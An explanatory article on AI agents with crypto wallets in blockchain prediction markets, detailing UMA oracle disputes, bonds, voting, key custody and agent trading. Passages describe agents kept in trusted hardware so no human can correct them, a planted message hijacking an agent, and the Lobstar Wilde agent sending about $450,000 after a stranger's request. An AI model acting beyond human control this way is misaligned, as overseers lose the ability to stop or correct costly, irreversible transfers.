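# AI agents with wallets in blockchain prediction markets and oracles

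## Prediction markets, oracles and agents with wallets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Some of these markets run on blockchains, which are ledgers maintained jointly by many computers, and a program holds the traders' money and pays it out. The program cannot find out on its own who won an election or whether a ceasefire held, so it relies on an oracle, a process that supplies it with information about outside events. On Polymarket, the largest blockchain prediction market, people report outcomes and put up money that they lose if they are wrong. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on reports that remain in dispute. AI agents, software built on language models that plans and acts with little human approval, now trade in prediction markets with real money. Researchers are also testing whether language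 models can report and judge the outcomes.

### The contract and its price

The usual contract is binary. A market on "Will it rain in Paris on Tuesday?", for example, would have a YES token and a NO token. On Polymarket, a YES token pays one USDC if the answer is yes and zero otherwise (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026, *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*). USDC is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep it worth one US dollar.

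The price of a YES token therefore lies between $0 and $1, and traders commonly read it as a probability. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that traders have an incentive to buy if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and to sell if they think it is less likely. Suppose YES costs $0.40 and a trader puts the chance of rain at 55%. A hundred tokens cost $40 and have an expected payout of $55, so the expected profit is $15. In general, a trader who thinks the probability is q and pays price p expects to gain q − p on each token, before fees. Such purchases push the price up until the remaining traders no longer find it cheap. Reading the price as a probability is approximate, since fees and caution keep some people from trading and rich traders move the price more than poor ones.

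Mancino and colleagues compared prices with outcomes in 679 of Polymarket's biggest markets. In markets that made up 68.2% of the trading volume, the price a week before the end was within 25 cents of the final payout, and the average gap was about 3 cents. In the remaining markets, the average gap was about 55 cents. These averages are weaker evidence that prices can be read as probabilities than they appear, because grouping markets by the size of the gap guarantees a small average in the first group. The 25-cent cutoff also counts a YES price of 0.667 for Donald Trump, a week before the 2024 US election, as a poor forecast, although that price would have been exactly right if his chance of winning was two in three.

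### Smart contracts and the oracle problem

A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, holds the traders' money and pays it out by fixed rules. In most cases nobody, including the author, can change the code after launch, so the two sides of the Paris bet don't have to trust each other or a bookmaker to hand over the winnings.

The same design cuts the program off from outside information. Every computer in the network has to rerun the program and get the same result. If the program could look up a weather website, one computer might get a reading of 0.8 millimetres and another, a minute later, a corrected reading of 1.1, and they would no longer agree on who owned the money. A smart contract can therefore use only data that somebody has already written to the blockchain. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting true data onto the blockchain and knowing whom to trust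 to write it. If the contract accepts a false report, it pays out as if the report were true. Kota cites losses of more than $400 million from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. That figure covers all of decentralised finance, which includes lending and trading services as well as prediction markets.

Markets deal with the problem in different ways. At Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, employees check each outcome against a source named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. Chainlink, a network of independent data suppliers, automatically feeds asset prices and similar figures to smart contracts, which works well for numbers but badly for questions of interpretation. UMA, the protocol behind most of Polymarket's markets, is an optimistic oracle, which means it accepts a reported answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. Polymarket uses UMA to settle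 its ordinary markets and Chainlink to settle those on whether an asset's price will rise or fall, according to its documentation.

### Wallets and payments that nobody can reverse

A blockchain wallet is a set of cryptographic keys, or a contract they control, that lets whoever holds the keys spend funds and sign transactions. Banks require a name and a legal person behind an account, but a blockchain address requires neither, so software can hold a wallet as easily as a human can.

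*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains why mistakes by agents with wallets are costly. In ordinary finance, a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, and a government can order it to freeze an account. On a blockchain, nobody can erase a transaction that the network has accepted. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that was supposed to tip someone about $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

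Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify their customers and refuse them. Issuers of stablecoins can freeze or confiscate tokens, which matters for a market that pays in USDC. Marino and Juels think users can evade both controls by choosing lax exchanges and stablecoins, or by passing funds through services that hide where they came from.

### AI agents and scripted bots

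Automated trading is much older than language models. A scripted bot follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026), a study of trading software for the Solana blockchain, sorts such bots by what they do: 137 place and manage orders under preset conditions, 134 buy new tokens in the first moments of trading, and 33 copy the trades of chosen wallets. A bot can do any of these jobs without a language model.

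In the Paris market, a scripted bot might read a forecast feed and buy YES whenever the forecast probability exceeds the price by ten points. It would work quickly and cheaply but be useless in a market on a court ruling. An AI agent has a goal and tools. It can read the market's rules, search the web for forecasts, decide how much to stake, and then trade in the court ruling market without new code. This flexibility also allows errors a script cannot make, such as misreading a rule or acting on a planted news story. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent can write and run its own script, and a mostly fixed program can call a language model for a single step.

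Much of the reporting on "AI trading" ignores this difference, which is also hard to see in the public ledger. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) labels activity as bot-like when the transactions bypass the graphical interface that people normally use. This method detects automation but doesn't show what made the decision. The addresses don't show it either, because they are pseudonymous keys, as *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) notes of Polymarket's trades. Any estimate of AI's share of trading that rests on such data alone measures, at best, the share of all automated trading.

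### One market from creation to payout

The Paris market begins with a **market creator**, who writes the question and its rules. Polymarket's rules name a source for the answer, an end date and how to treat awkward cases. Here they might say that the market resolves to YES if a particular weather station records at least one millimetre of rain between midnight and midnight, Paris time. They should also say what happens if the rain gauge breaks. An agent could draft the question and rules from a news feed and publish many such markets, but people will later dispute any careless wording.

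**Traders** then buy and sell. A trading agent compares its own estimate with the price, as in the example above, and can keep doing so all night as the forecasts change.

On Wednesday morning a **proposer** reports the outcome, say YES, and posts a bond, a deposit the proposer loses if the report is wrong. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives a bond of $750 and a reward of $2. An agent could fetch the station's reading and send the report within seconds, but on Polymarket it would need permission first. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes the change that closed this role to the general public. An audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin shows that the oracle serving Polymarket's newer contracts can restrict proposers in this way.

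Suppose the station recorded 0.8 millimetres. A **disputer** can challenge the report and post a matching bond. An agent would suit this work because it could check every report against the rules and the source, even in markets too small for people to bother checking. According to Kota, disputers challenge about 1.5% of reports. The rest take effect without a vote, so a false report that nobody notices in time becomes the official result.

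If the dispute persists, it goes to a vote in which each **voter** has one vote per staked UMA token. The voters must decide whether 0.8 millimetres counts as rain under the rules as written. An agent holding tokens could read the evidence and vote, but if a thousand agents running on the same model did so, they might all make the same mistake.

After the vote, the smart contract pays $1 for each winning token. If the final answer is NO, the trader who bought a hundred YES tokens for $40 loses the $40 and will not get it back even if the weather service later issues a correction.

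A language model could also serve as **the oracle's judge**, which would change the process itself. It would receive the question, the rules and the evidence, and its verdict would settle the market or at least stand until somebody appealed. The market's rules would give that verdict its force, whereas an agent acting as proposer risks its bond on an answer that others can challenge.

### What agents do with real money

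Trading is the role with solid evidence. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and live on Polymarket from 9 February. Each model made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes, without a human choosing its trades. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%, while their average loss on Polymarket was 1.1% over the shorter period. The experiment shows that agents can run a trading account by themselves for weeks. The losses are a poor guide to what an agent would earn today, because newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

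However, these agents did not fully control wallets, because the benchmark's software carried out their orders and they could not move funds to outside accounts. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) involves the blockchain more directly. It describes a system of several cooperating agents that studies successful Polymarket wallets, and live copies of those wallets' trades were confirmed on the blockchain in autumn 2026. Marino and Juels also list betting on blockchain prediction markets among the uses of agents that hold cryptocurrency, and point to the Olas Network, which runs such agents.

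The evidence on judging comes from tests. Kota gave three language models 1,189 Kalshi questions whose answers were already known, along with search results from the time. The best method of combining their answers was correct 83.43% of the time, and no payout depended on any of them. Such a test measures how well a model reads evidence, but it doesn't include people who would try to tamper with that evidence because they had money at stake.

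The case for agents as market creators, proposers, disputers and voters rests mostly on what a wallet allows. Anyone with the keys, the funds and, for proposers, a place on the approved list can fill these roles, so an agent can too. Some agents may already be doing so. Because pseudonymous addresses would hide them, the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none.

### The size of the market

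Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that prediction markets of all kinds had a record $123.6 billion in volume in October 2026, by a count from a16z crypto, an arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. That figure values every contract at its full possible payout, so a token bought for ten cents counts as a dollar. At the prices traders paid, the total was $22.7 billion. Open interest, the value of contracts still awaiting an outcome, was $3.1 billion, about double the $1.6 billion that a16z crypto's *Charts* showed during the football World Cup that summer.

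Most of this trading happens on regulated exchanges. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026), citing the data site DeFi Rate, reports October volume of $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket US, Polymarket's separate American exchange. For the blockchain platform, TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* added up the trades recorded on the ledger and found an average of $86.6 million a day in the 30 days to 2 November. That is roughly $2.6 billion in total, or about a ninth of the $22.7 billion if the two counts are comparable.

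Volume figures for prediction markets may not be quite comparable, because they vary a great deal with the counting method. The raw records show both sides of each trade, so a simple sum counts the same money twice. Kota reports more than $33 billion for Polymarket in 2025 alone, whereas Mancino and colleagues, who count each trade once and at the price paid, get $28.41 billion for the 27 months from January 2024 to March 2026.

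Elections attract most of the attention but account for a small share of trading. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the 2026 US elections at $2.7 billion across the two companies, down from $8.5 billion for 2024. TickFoundry found that the midterms made up 3.4% of trading on Polymarket, the blockchain platform, in the month before election day, while sports and esports made up 71%. Final scores are seldom disputed, so the money that depends on how UMA's voters read a disputed rule is likely to be a small part of that $2.6 billion, concentrated in markets where the wording or the facts are unclear.

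## How an optimistic oracle settles a market

Most reports on Polymarket go unchallenged, so few markets reach a vote of UMA's token holders. Even in the other markets, the possibility of a vote gives proposers a reason not to file a false report if they expect to lose the vote and their bond. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the bond, how long others have to object, and how voters reach a decision.

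### The request and its rules

When Polymarket creates a market, its software sends UMA the question and the rules as a request for an answer. If the request is later disputed, voters can answer YES or NO, or say that the report came too early.

If a market's rules turn out to be incomplete after trading has begun, Polymarket may publish "additional context" on the blockchain, which voters should take into account. For example, if the Paris rain gauge broke at noon, a clarification might name a backup station. Polymarket says a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. Since Polymarket writes the clarifications, it has some influence over how its own markets settle.

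### Who can report an outcome

Only a minority of Polymarket's markets now let anyone propose an outcome, though Polymarket still tells users on its help page that anyone can. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), one of UMA's numbered improvement proposals, proposed a new version of the oracle, Managed Optimistic Oracle V2, which lets Polymarket easily set the bond, the challenge window and the permitted proposers for each request. Token holders passed the proposal on 6 August 2025, as The Block reported, and the restriction on proposers took effect on 5 September.

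The first whitelist had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, which gives the count as 40, supports the change with figures from the previous three months. The listed addresses had made 96% of all proposals and been right 99.7% of the time, while everyone else had been right 85.8% of the time. These figures imply that the excluded proposers made 4% of the proposals but about two-thirds of the mistakes.

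UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. A comparison of two months can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of markets. However, incorrect proposals fell by about as much as one would expect from excluding the people who made most of them.

UMA has since made the list easier to join, and the list had grown to 177 addresses by November 2025. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Risk Labs updates the list every month and can depart from these criteria. Newcomers can build a record on the requests Polymarket leaves open to everyone, but PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* confirms that most markets accept reports only from listed addresses. Anyone can still dispute a report.

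The criteria are based on an address's record, not its owner's identity, so software can qualify. PolymarketGuide reports a critic's claim that most addresses on the original list were bots. This is hard to check because the addresses are anonymous.

### The challenge window

Once a proposer has reported that it rained in Paris, others have two hours by default to object. The window can be much shorter for reports that are easy to check. UMA gives the example of 15 minutes for the result of a football match. Risk Labs also runs an automated system that flags doubtful reports. A flagged report stays open to challenge past the normal deadline, with no fixed time limit, until a review team at Risk Labs ends the extension.

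The extension gives people more time to catch a false report, but it makes the result depend on whether Risk Labs flags the right reports. A false report on a minor market could still become final within minutes if the system doesn't flag it.

### Bonds and who receives them

The usual deposit of $750 has two parts: a $250 fee whose level UMA's token holders set, and a $500 bond whose level Polymarket sets. A disputer must match the full amount. *UMIP-188*, a 2025 proposal to raise the fee, explains how UMA divides the money after the vote. The winner gets the full deposit back plus half of the loser's bond, and UMA's treasury keeps the other half and the loser's fee. Some markets have a smaller bond, with the following results:

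| Deposit on each side | Loser loses | Winner gains | UMA's treasury receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 ($500 bond, $250 fee) | $750 | $250 | $500 |
| $500 ($250 bond, $250 fee) | $500 | $125 | $375 |

A disputer therefore risks $750 to gain $250. If q is the probability that voters side with the disputer, the expected profit is 250q − 750(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 75%. With the smaller deposit, q must be above 80%. Someone who thinks a report is probably wrong, but isn't sure how voters will read the rules, would lose money on average by disputing it. Traders have a further incentive, because a successful dispute can save the money they have in the market. A person holding 10,000 NO tokens in the Paris market might reasonably dispute a YES report with a much lower chance of success.

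Proposers risk more relative to their reward. At the $2 reward mentioned earlier, losing one deposit cancels the income from 375 correct reports. This risk encourages proposers to be careful, but it also discourages them from reporting on ambiguous markets.

*UMIP-188*, which would have doubled the fee to $500, argued that disputes had become a burden, with voters facing six votes per round on average and sometimes more than 20, and Risk Labs spending an average of $584 per vote to reimburse their transaction costs. Opponents replied that higher deposits would shut out ordinary users. They also pointed out that deposits bore little relation to the money at stake, since a sports market with $2 million in volume might require $350 while a market with $100 in volume required $750. The fee was still $250 in August 2026, according to the figures in *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing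 86 poisoned requests*, a forum post by someone who runs an automated proposer.

The post also shows how an attacker can use the deposit against a bot. Over about fifteen hours on 10 and 11 August, someone created 7,605 copies of real Polymarket requests. The operator's bot answered 88 of them, depositing $55,250, because it matched requests to markets by a number in the text, which the copies reproduced exactly. Those 88 copies had a challenge window of a billion seconds, or 31.7 years, while real sports requests that week had windows of 10, 15 or 30 minutes. The operator could recover money before 2058 only if someone disputed the reports, so they disputed 86 themselves. Someone on both sides of a dispute gets back everything except the treasury's share, which here came to $37,875. The operator asked UMA's token holders for a refund and changed the bot to start from Polymarket's own record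 of which request belongs to which market.

### Why the first dispute restarts the process

After the first dispute in a Polymarket market, UMA opens a second request with the same rules and the market ignores the first, so a single dispute does not send the market to a vote. Suppose the first proposer in the Paris market misread the station's 0.8 millimetres and reported YES. After a challenge, another proposer can report NO, and the market pays out on that answer if nobody objects. UMA does this so that one person's mistake does not delay everyone's payout for days.

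OpenZeppelin (2026) notes in its audit of UMA's newer contracts that the first dispute still goes to the voters. Their answer decides only who gets the two deposits.

If somebody disputes the second report too, the market can't settle until the vote. Polymarket estimates that a disputed market takes four to six days to settle. Two disputes, at a combined risk of $1,500, can therefore delay a market of any size for most of a week. According to *UMIP-188*, one cause of needless disputes is traders who propose or dispute to move a market's odds.

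### The token vote

UMA calls its voting system the Data Verification Mechanism. Before the vote, people debate for 24 to 48 hours, posting evidence and arguments on UMA's Discord server. Voters then submit encrypted votes during a 24-hour commit phase and open them during a 24-hour reveal phase. According to PolymarketGuide, voters can change their vote until the commit phase ends, and votes they fail to open do not count.

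The secrecy stops late voters from copying the majority. This matters because UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the final result. UMA has no independent way to check whether 0.8 millimetres counts as rain, so it treats the winning answer as correct. To earn the reward, a voter must predict what the others will choose. If voters can't confer, the best prediction is usually the answer that follows most naturally from the rules and the evidence. That answer is a Schelling point, the choice people expect others to make when they are rewarded for matching.

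In practice, UMA's voters do discuss their votes, because the debate is public and anyone can announce how they intend to vote. In spring 2025 UMA began warning voters not to rely on other people's comments. It also let them sort comments by newest first, to reduce the influence of early commenters. Neither step prevents large holders from agreeing on an answer in advance.

Voters who choose the losing answer, or fail to vote, lose 0.1% of their stake for each such vote. Under the slashing rules described in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the lost tokens go to the voters who chose the winning answer, in proportion to their stakes. Suppose holders have staked 20 million UMA tokens, with 16 million behind NO in the Paris dispute and 4 million behind YES. The YES side loses 4,000 tokens. A NO voter with 10,000 staked tokens receives 2.5 of them, while a YES voter with the same stake loses 10.

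These penalties are small. UMA chose the rate so that someone who never votes, or always votes wrongly, loses roughly what they earn from staking. A voter with a large bet on the outcome might therefore accept the penalty. Voters who want to leave must wait seven days before withdrawing their tokens.

### The 65% threshold

Two conditions must hold for a result to count. At least 5 million tokens must vote, and the winning answer must have the support of 65% of all staked tokens. The second threshold used to be 50%. The 2025 proposal to raise it, *Increase SPAT to 65%*, did take effect: UMA announced the change that spring, and its documentation gives 65% as the current figure. (SPAT is UMA's abbreviation for the threshold.)

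The rule counts staked tokens whose holders don't vote, so the winning answer needs a larger share of the votes cast when turnout is lower. In 2025, an average of 92% of staked tokens took part in each vote. At that turnout, the winning answer needs about 71% of the votes cast. At the year's lowest turnout, 67%, it would have needed 97%.

When no answer reaches the threshold, the vote moves to the next round. The proposal's data suggest that a second round is usually enough, although they come from votes held under the old 50% threshold. Of the 14 votes that had rolled over in the preceding year, 13 passed in the second round, with an average majority of 77%. The other one passed in the third round with a 59% majority, which would not be enough today.

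The higher threshold makes it harder to force a false answer through, because an attacker needs 65% of the stake instead of just over half. It also makes a true answer easier to block, because holders of just over 35% can now stop any result by voting for something else or not voting, instead of needing about half. If a vote keeps failing, UMA deletes it and the question goes unresolved. This happens after four rounds according to UMA's documentation and five according to the proposal.

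After a successful vote, the market pays out. If the voters decide the report came too early, the market stays open instead and UMA creates another request.

### How often people dispute reports

UMA said in spring 2025 that 98% of reports passed without a dispute. It said more than 80% of disputes concerned timing, meaning that someone had reported a result, perhaps the correct one, before the event was over. UMA concluded from these figures that people seriously challenge the truth of only about 0.4% of reports.

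The second figure is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in *UMIP-188* for May 2025. That month people disputed 1.8% of reports:

- In 0.9% of reports, the disputer won because the report came too early.
- In 0.1%, the disputer won because the answer was wrong.
- In 0.8%, the disputer lost.

Half of the disputes were thus confirmed cases of bad timing. For the share to reach 80%, about two-thirds of the failed disputes would also have to be about timing, and the proposal gives no reasons for the failed disputes.

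UMA also stated that its voters agree on 99.6% of the requests that reach a vote. This figure appears to be a mistake, since it is what remains after subtracting the 0.4% from all reports, including the great majority that nobody voted on. *UMIP-188* gives a more direct measure of agreement. In 98% of votes, more than 90% of voters chose the same side.

Disputes have become rarer since then. UMA now says it resolves 99.8% of requests without a vote. The whitelist probably accounts for part of the change. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a false report that nobody challenges counts as a success.

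### What OOReporter and Protocol V2 changed

In autumn 2026, Polymarket began adding support to its developer tools for Protocol V2, a new generation of its market contracts. A contract called OOReporter connects these markets to UMA. Polymarket's own adapter contract used to open the requests. Now Polymarket registers a question and its rules, and UMA's software opens the request, pays the reward into it and sets the bond and the challenge window.

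The sequence of report, dispute, second report and vote is unchanged, but the more important differences are in who can intervene. OpenZeppelin found that after the challenge window closes, a report becomes final only once the resolver, an account with special permission, settles it. This allows Risk Labs to hold a report for review. The contract sets no limit on how long a market can remain unresolved. On Polymarket's side, an administrator or arbitrator can also set the result directly.

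OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone with such powers is honest, so it did not examine what they could do if they weren't. The powers are not entirely new, as ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* described an emergency mechanism in 2024 that let approved accounts resolve certain groups of markets. Still, a trader in a V2 market has to trust a few people at Polymarket and UMA as well as the token holders.

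Polymarket's developer guide *Get resolution state* lists three kinds of reporter that can resolve a V2 market: UMA's oracle, Chainlink, and an ordinary account controlled by whoever has its key. According to Polymarket's help page, second disputes still go to holders of UMA tokens, and no Polymarket token has taken over disputes.

### Markets that Chainlink settles

The up-or-down markets that Chainlink settles need no vote. Chainlink supplies an average price at the start of a fixed period and another at the end, and the market resolves to Up if the second is equal to or higher than the first. Since August 2026, the five-minute cryptocurrency markets have used averages over 60 seconds. Before then, they relied on a single price, so a trader could have changed the outcome by moving that price for an instant.

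A Chainlink rainfall feed could settle the Paris market if the rules required "at least 1.0 millimetres at this station", but it could not determine how the market should settle if the gauge broke.

### Reality.eth and Kleros

Reality.eth, another oracle, handles disputes differently. Anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, and anyone can then replace that answer by posting at least twice as much. Each new answer restarts the timer. When the timer runs out, the latest answer becomes final, and the people who gave wrong answers lose their bonds to those who were right.

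Because the bond doubles with each new answer, a long dispute gets expensive. If the first answer in the Paris market carried a $10 bond, the eleventh would need $10,240. A liar has to keep raising the stake against everyone who knows the truth, and each false answer increases the reward for correcting it. But the honest side needs money too, and a rich liar could outbid a few people with small savings. Reality.eth therefore lets anyone pay a fee to send the question to an arbitrator, chosen at the start by whoever asked it.

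Kleros is one such arbitrator. Its jurors stake a token called PNK, and the system randomly draws a small panel, often three people. A larger stake raises a juror's chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and those in the minority lose part of their stake. The losing side can pay to appeal to a panel of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen.

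A small panel takes less effort, but dishonest holders can gain a majority by chance. If they own 30% of the staked tokens and each seat is drawn independently, they would have a majority about 22% of the time on a panel of three, about 13% on a panel of seven, and about 5% on a panel of fifteen. In UMA's vote, the same 30% would always lose if the other holders all voted and agreed, but every voter has to attend to every dispute.

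### Augur and the splitting token

Augur, one of the oldest blockchain prediction markets, also uses growing stakes but has a different last resort. A first reporter stakes REP, Augur's token, on an outcome. Others can overturn it by together staking 2A − 3S REP on a different outcome, where A is the total stake on all outcomes so far and S is the stake already on the outcome they prefer.

For example, if the first report of YES in the Paris market had a stake of 100 REP, overturning it would take 200 REP on NO. Restoring YES would then take another 300 REP (2 × 300 − 3 × 100). After every successful challenge, the leading outcome has two-thirds of the total stake. If that outcome becomes final, the winners' reward comes from the losers' third.

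When a successful challenge involves at least 2.5% of all REP, Augur splits into separate versions of itself, called universes, one for each possible outcome. REP holders have 60 days to move their tokens into one of these universes, and they cannot move them back. The universe that receives the most REP takes over Augur's other unfinished markets.

The designers argue that traders will want to use the universe with the true outcome, so tokens in a universe with a false outcome will lose their value. Attackers could win the count and still be left with worthless tokens. This works only if traders can recognise the true outcome and are willing to leave a false universe. A split also disrupts every market on the platform, including those that nobody disputed.

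UMA has no such exit. If a majority votes for a false answer, both sides still hold the same token afterwards, so any fall in its price hurts the minority too.

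## How agents hold money and trade in prediction markets

An agent that trades on a blockchain signs its orders with its wallet's private key, a secret number. How the operator stores that key affects how much the agent can lose and whether a person can intervene.

### Who controls the keys

In the simplest arrangement, the operator copies the wallet's private key into the agent's software. A Polymarket bot on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, works this way. It looks for markets, researches them with the search service Perplexity, gets a probability from Anthropic's model Claude and trades when the price looks wrong. The operator turns on live trading once, at launch, and the bot places orders without asking for approval. Since the operator also has the key, they can withdraw the money at any time. But a thief who gets into the computer can copy the key, and nothing in the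 wallet itself prevents the agent from spending the whole balance.

A signing service keeps the key away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a company that stores keys in isolated hardware and signs transactions on request. The operator can set rules that cap the amount, list the permitted recipients or limit how often the agent transacts, and the service signs only transactions that follow them. For example, an agent might be allowed to spend up to $100 per order, and only at Polymarket's exchange contract.

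A contract wallet is a smart contract that applies similar rules on the blockchain. Safe, a common one, can require several signatures, so that a human has to co-sign large transfers. Its owners can also add modules, which let an agent make certain transactions alone, and guards, which check each transaction before it goes through.

These limits can fail. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* presents a toolkit with built-in spending limits but concedes that "guardrails are just more code, and code has bugs". The toolkit puts all the checks in one small component that the rest of the program can't bypass, which leaves less code to audit. A limit can also work as designed and still fail to prevent losses. A cap of $100 per order allows a hundred bad orders unless there is also a daily cap, and a list of approved recipients doesn't stop an agent from losing money in an approved market.

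The last arrangement is meant to remove human control altogether by keeping the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware can also prove which program is running inside it, so outsiders can check that the program has no instruction to hand over the key. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people who build or study such agents. One had built an agent whose developer could not log in to its email account. They found that the main motive was distrust of people. One interviewee explained that investors worry less that someone will suddenly sell off an agent's tokens if no human has the key.

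Whether a person can be locked out depends on who can update the program. The same developer said his company lets a single key holder, a group of signers or a vote of token holders approve updates. Any of them could approve a new version that sends the money elsewhere. People can also stop an agent without touching its wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an operator can shut down the servers or the model an agent relies on. If the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI, that company can close the account. An agent can avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, but it still needs a computer that somebody keeps running.

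If people are locked out of an agent's wallet, nobody can correct the agent's mistakes. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the program from tampering but does not improve its decisions. If the model misreads a market, or a planted message hijacks it, the hardware will still sign the bad transaction. If the agent breaks down and nobody else has a key, the money could be stuck for good.

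### Paying for data with x402

A trading agent also has to pay for data and forecasts, often a few cents at a time. Card fees are too high for such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a flat $0.30 fee, which would leave one cent of a $0.31 payment. x402, a payment standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, uses stablecoins instead. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, the agent requests some data, and the server replies with the code 402 ("Payment Required") and its terms. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and a third party called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on the blockchain.

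Supporters cite tens to hundreds of millions of such payments as evidence of an economy run by agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) explains that the count is weak evidence because the ledger doesn't show who controls a payment. The facilitator also covers the transaction fee, so one person can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that the money moving through one x402 system was still negligible.

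### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 the software engineer Nik Pash gave his agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. On 22 February a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens.

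Reported losses differ because they are based on different prices for the same tokens. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives a value of about $250,000 at the time of the transfer. Whale Alert gives $441,788, close to the $450,000 that Marino and Juels cite. These are paper values, since selling 5% of all LOBSTAR at once would have pushed the price down. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. The original $50,000 in SOL was not part of the transfer.

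DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that Pash blamed a technical fault that reset the agent's session. ChainCatcher reports that the agent recovered its identity from its logs but did not check what was in its wallet. Others suspect a decimal error, and Sikder reports that the agent sent 1,000 times too many tokens. The size of the transfer is consistent with this, since a thousandth of it would have been worth about $250 at the lower price, close to the $300 requested. The agent may have meant to pay in LOBSTAR and put the decimal point three places off, and the reset could explain why it didn't notice.

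The story about the uncle may have been false, but its author asked for only 4 SOL and did not break into anything, so sealing the key in a TEE would have made no difference. A spending cap might not have helped either if it covered only SOL, because the agent sent a token that its operator had never put in the wallet. Requiring a human to co-sign any transfer worth more than $1,000 could have stopped the transfer.

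### How Omenstrat and Polystrat trade

Olas, a project that builds agents for blockchains, offers two that trade in prediction markets. Omenstrat has traded since 2023 on Omen, a small market on the Gnosis blockchain, and Polystrat has traded on Polymarket since February 2026. Users install an app, put money in and let the agent trade. Polystrat's users can describe a strategy in plain English or keep the default, which Olas labels "risky" (*Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot*, 2026).

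The agent first scans open markets and reads their questions and prices. It can easily misread a question, and a good forecast loses money if the agent has misunderstood what YES means. In the *Prediction Arena* experiment, Zhang and colleagues therefore told their models to check before every trade what would make each side win.

The agent then needs news and a probability estimate. According to Olas' *Omenstrat*, it buys forecasts from other agents, called mechs, which use AI tools to analyse current news and data. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) lists GPT-4.1, a ranking of the forecasting tools and x402 payments for outside services among recent upgrades. David Minarsch, who heads Valory, the company behind Olas, told CoinDesk in *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* (March 2026) that asking an ordinary model about a market usually does no better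 than a coin flip. He put the accuracy of Valory's specialised tools at "up to 70% and higher".

If the forecast differs enough from the price, the agent chooses an amount and signs an order. Polystrat runs on the user's own computer, keeps the money in a Safe contract wallet, and acts within permissions the user grants. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* describes how Polymarket matches the signed order with someone else's off the blockchain, after which its exchange contract swaps the tokens for USDC on the Polygon blockchain.

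Finally, the agent waits for the oracle to report the outcome and collects any winnings. If people dispute the outcome, the agent may have to wait days for its money unless it sells its tokens at a discount.

### What one trade is worth

If the agent estimates a 70% chance of rain in Paris and a YES token costs $0.60, its expected profit per token is the estimate minus the price, or $0.10 before fees.

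If the agent's estimate is 0.10 too high, the true chance is 60%, and the expected profit is zero before trading costs and negative after them. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* implies that, in markets near even odds, a buyer typically pays about 2% to 4% more than the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers. Polymarket's fees came to about 1% of the money traded in the year to August 2026, according to figures in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery. If the midpoint is $0.60, the two costs total roughly two to three cents per token. After these costs, the agent can expect to make seven or eight cents per token if its estimate is right and to lose two or three if the market price is right.

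An agent can avoid most of these costs by posting its own offer and waiting for someone to accept it. But it may find no taker, and other traders are most eager to accept an old offer when news has made it a bad deal for the agent.

The agent is also more likely to be wrong about the markets it chooses than about markets in general. If it checks a thousand markets and bets on the twenty where it disagrees most with the price, those twenty will include many of its worst errors. An agent whose estimates are accurate on average can still lose money this way.

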